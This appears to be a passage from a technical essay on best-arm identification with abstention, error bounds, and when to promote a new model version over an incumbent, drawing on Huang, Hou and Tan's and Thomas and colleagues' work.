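In *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) develop a theory of how much an algorithm gains from being allowed to abstain. In best-arm identification, a learner divides T measurements among several candidates, called arms, and then names the best one. Huang, Hou and Tan let the learner give no answer in a small share α of cases. They count an error only when the learner names the wrong candidate, and they average over many problems drawn from a known normal distribution.

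If the learner must always name a winner, its average error rate for large T is at least about

√(2/π) · κ/√T.

If it can abstain, the best possible rate falls roughly as

exp[−α²T/(8κ²)].

Here κ measures how often the best two candidates are nearly tied. The chance that the gap between them is smaller than a small number g is about κg. This κ is different from the one in the promotion-round model.

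Near-ties explain both formulas. With T measurements, no method can reliably separate two candidates whose gap is much smaller than 1/√T. Such pairs occur in a share of problems proportional to κ/√T, and a learner that has to choose gets many of them wrong. A learner that can abstain on a share α of all problems does so on the closest pairs, which removes those with gaps below about α/κ. For two candidates with a gap g, the error rate falls roughly as exp(−g²T/8), and substituting g = α/κ gives the second formula.

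For two candidates whose true values come from a standard normal distribution, with measurement noise of one unit, κ is 1/√π, or about 0.56. With 10,000 measurements, the formulas give an error rate of about 0.45% when the algorithm must pick a winner and about 0.005% when it abstains in 5% of cases. The second figure is a rough upper limit, because the formula leaves out factors that make the error smaller. The table compares this figure with a direct calculation in which each candidate gets half the measurements.

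| Measurements | Error rate, forced choice | Error rate, abstaining in 5% of cases | Exponential formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.13% | 37% |
| 4,000 | 0.7% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.000001% | 0.005% |

The formula describes how fast the error falls but can be a poor guide to its size. With 1,000 measurements, it gives a figure far above even the forced-choice error.

Huang and colleagues also propose a sampling method that comes as close to the limit as the theory allows. It takes most of its measurements from the current leader and its closest rivals, and returns no winner when the evidence for the leader is weakest. In simulations with five candidates, it made fewer errors than equal sampling at every budget they tried.

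The large gain from abstaining disappears on a single fixed problem with a nonzero gap between the candidates. The forced-choice error already falls exponentially there, because the gap doesn't shrink as data accumulate. If two candidates differ by 0.1 and the learner has 10,000 measurements, a forced choice is wrong about 2.9 times in 10 million. A learner that may abstain in at most 5% of runs is wrong about 2.1 times in 10 million. The 5% limit applies to each problem separately, so the learner can't save its abstentions for harder problems.

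The averaged version seems to describe a promotion pipeline better, because a pipeline faces a series of different rounds, but it assumes that exact ties never happen. In the Optimizely experiments, about 70% of the changes had no effect, and an abstention rate of 5% would cover only a small part of those.

### What a wrong choice between near-equals costs

In the theory, every wrong choice counts equally, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates loses little, as in A/B tests. In the two-candidate example with 10,000 measurements, when a forced choice picks the wrong candidate, it is worse than the right one by only 0.0125 on average. The average gap between two candidates is 1.13, about 90 times as large. Averaged over all cases, including those where the choice is right, a forced choice loses less than 0.0001.

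Abstention also withholds many correct answers. In the 5% of cases where the learner abstains, the leader would have been right about 91% of the time, so the learner gives up about ten correct answers for each small mistake it avoids.

Whether to promote a candidate depends on how the nearly tied candidates compare with the incumbent. If two new versions of a model are almost equal and both are far better than the current one, the team should promote either of them. Abstaining would give up a large improvement just to avoid picking the slightly worse version. If a candidate is nearly tied with the incumbent, keeping the incumbent loses little performance and saves the work of switching. A team should therefore abstain when it is unsure whether the leading candidate beats the incumbent, not when it is unsure which candidate is leading.

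In some cases, the winner's identity matters in itself. A drug company choosing between two compounds for a long trial may care about differences too small for the screening test to detect, and it can send both for further testing. Huang and colleagues list follow-up experiments, expert review and a conservative default as possible next steps when an algorithm abstains.

### Fixing the error rate first

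A team may prefer to choose an acceptable error rate and collect as much data as it takes. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, a follow-up from October, covers this case. With a permitted error rate δ and abstention rate α, both small, the average number of measurements is proportional to

κ²/(α + δ) × [1 + log((α + δ)/δ)].

Without abstention, the data required grows in proportion to 1/δ, so cutting the error rate δ from 0.1% to 0.001% takes 100 times as much data. With abstention in 5% of cases, the same cut only about doubles the amount. The gap is again due to nearly tied pairs, because a learner that has to answer can spend enormous numbers of measurements on a few of them.

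The algorithm that achieves this, Screen-and-Confirm, measures all the candidates equally, in batches that grow until one candidate is clearly ahead. It then estimates how much data a reliable confirmation would take. If the estimate is too high, it stops, usually without an answer. Otherwise it collects new data and names the leader only if the new data confirm the lead.

If the limits on error and abstention must hold for every individual problem, abstaining again has almost no benefit. At low error rates, it can save at most a share α of the measurements, or 5% in this example. A learner can save that much by abstaining at random in 5% of cases before it measures anything.

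### What abstention costs

Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every Seldonian guarantee, so a designer also has to consider how often an algorithm finds something useful. A pipeline with a strict bound and little data can stagnate for a long time without anyone noticing, because each rejection looks like the safeguard working correctly. One check is to run the pipeline on a candidate known to be better, such as the current version compared with a deliberately weakened copy, and measure how often the candidate passes.

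A longer test delays the benefit of a good candidate, even if the candidate passes in the end. Suppose the test would take eight more weeks. If the candidate is one point better, users lose eight weeks of that gain. If it is one point worse and the team would withdraw it after two weeks of use, the longer test prevents only two weeks of that loss. The extra testing is then worthwhile only if the candidate is more than four times as likely to be harmful as helpful. That threshold is much lower when the harm is large or the team can't undo it.

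The incumbent can also get worse before the team finds a successor. Users' habits change, attackers adapt, and a product may stop suiting its customers. Thomas and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the environment stays the same, though they mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because it changes. If the standard is an old measurement of the incumbent, a result of "No Solution Found" may leave the team with a policy that no longer meets that standard. Remeasuring the incumbent alongside the candidates avoids this.

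The bar for replacing an incumbent should also fall as the incumbent ages, because replacing it becomes less risky. In the worked example, the best bar is 18 points when the average candidate is two points worse than the incumbent. If the incumbent declines by 0.1 points a round and the candidates don't change in quality, the bar should fall by 0.9 points a round and reach zero after 20 rounds. A team that keeps its original bar therefore becomes too cautious. Sometimes a team can't keep the incumbent at all, for instance when a supplier retires the model that a product depends on.

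A team whose algorithm returns no winner will usually try again, which carries the same risk as resubmitting a failed Stockfish change. The 2015 paper on policy improvement originally put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

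Reusing test data adds to the problem. Thomas and colleagues' preferred version keeps all its earlier test episodes, even though these have influenced which policies it tries next. They consider the resulting bias small and accept it because the growing test set makes real improvements much easier to confirm and the strict bound is quite conservative.

A team can keep the overall guarantee by dividing the permitted error among its attempts in advance. With 20 attempts and a total of 5%, each attempt gets 0.25%. A candidate then has to lead by 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, so good candidates fail more often too.
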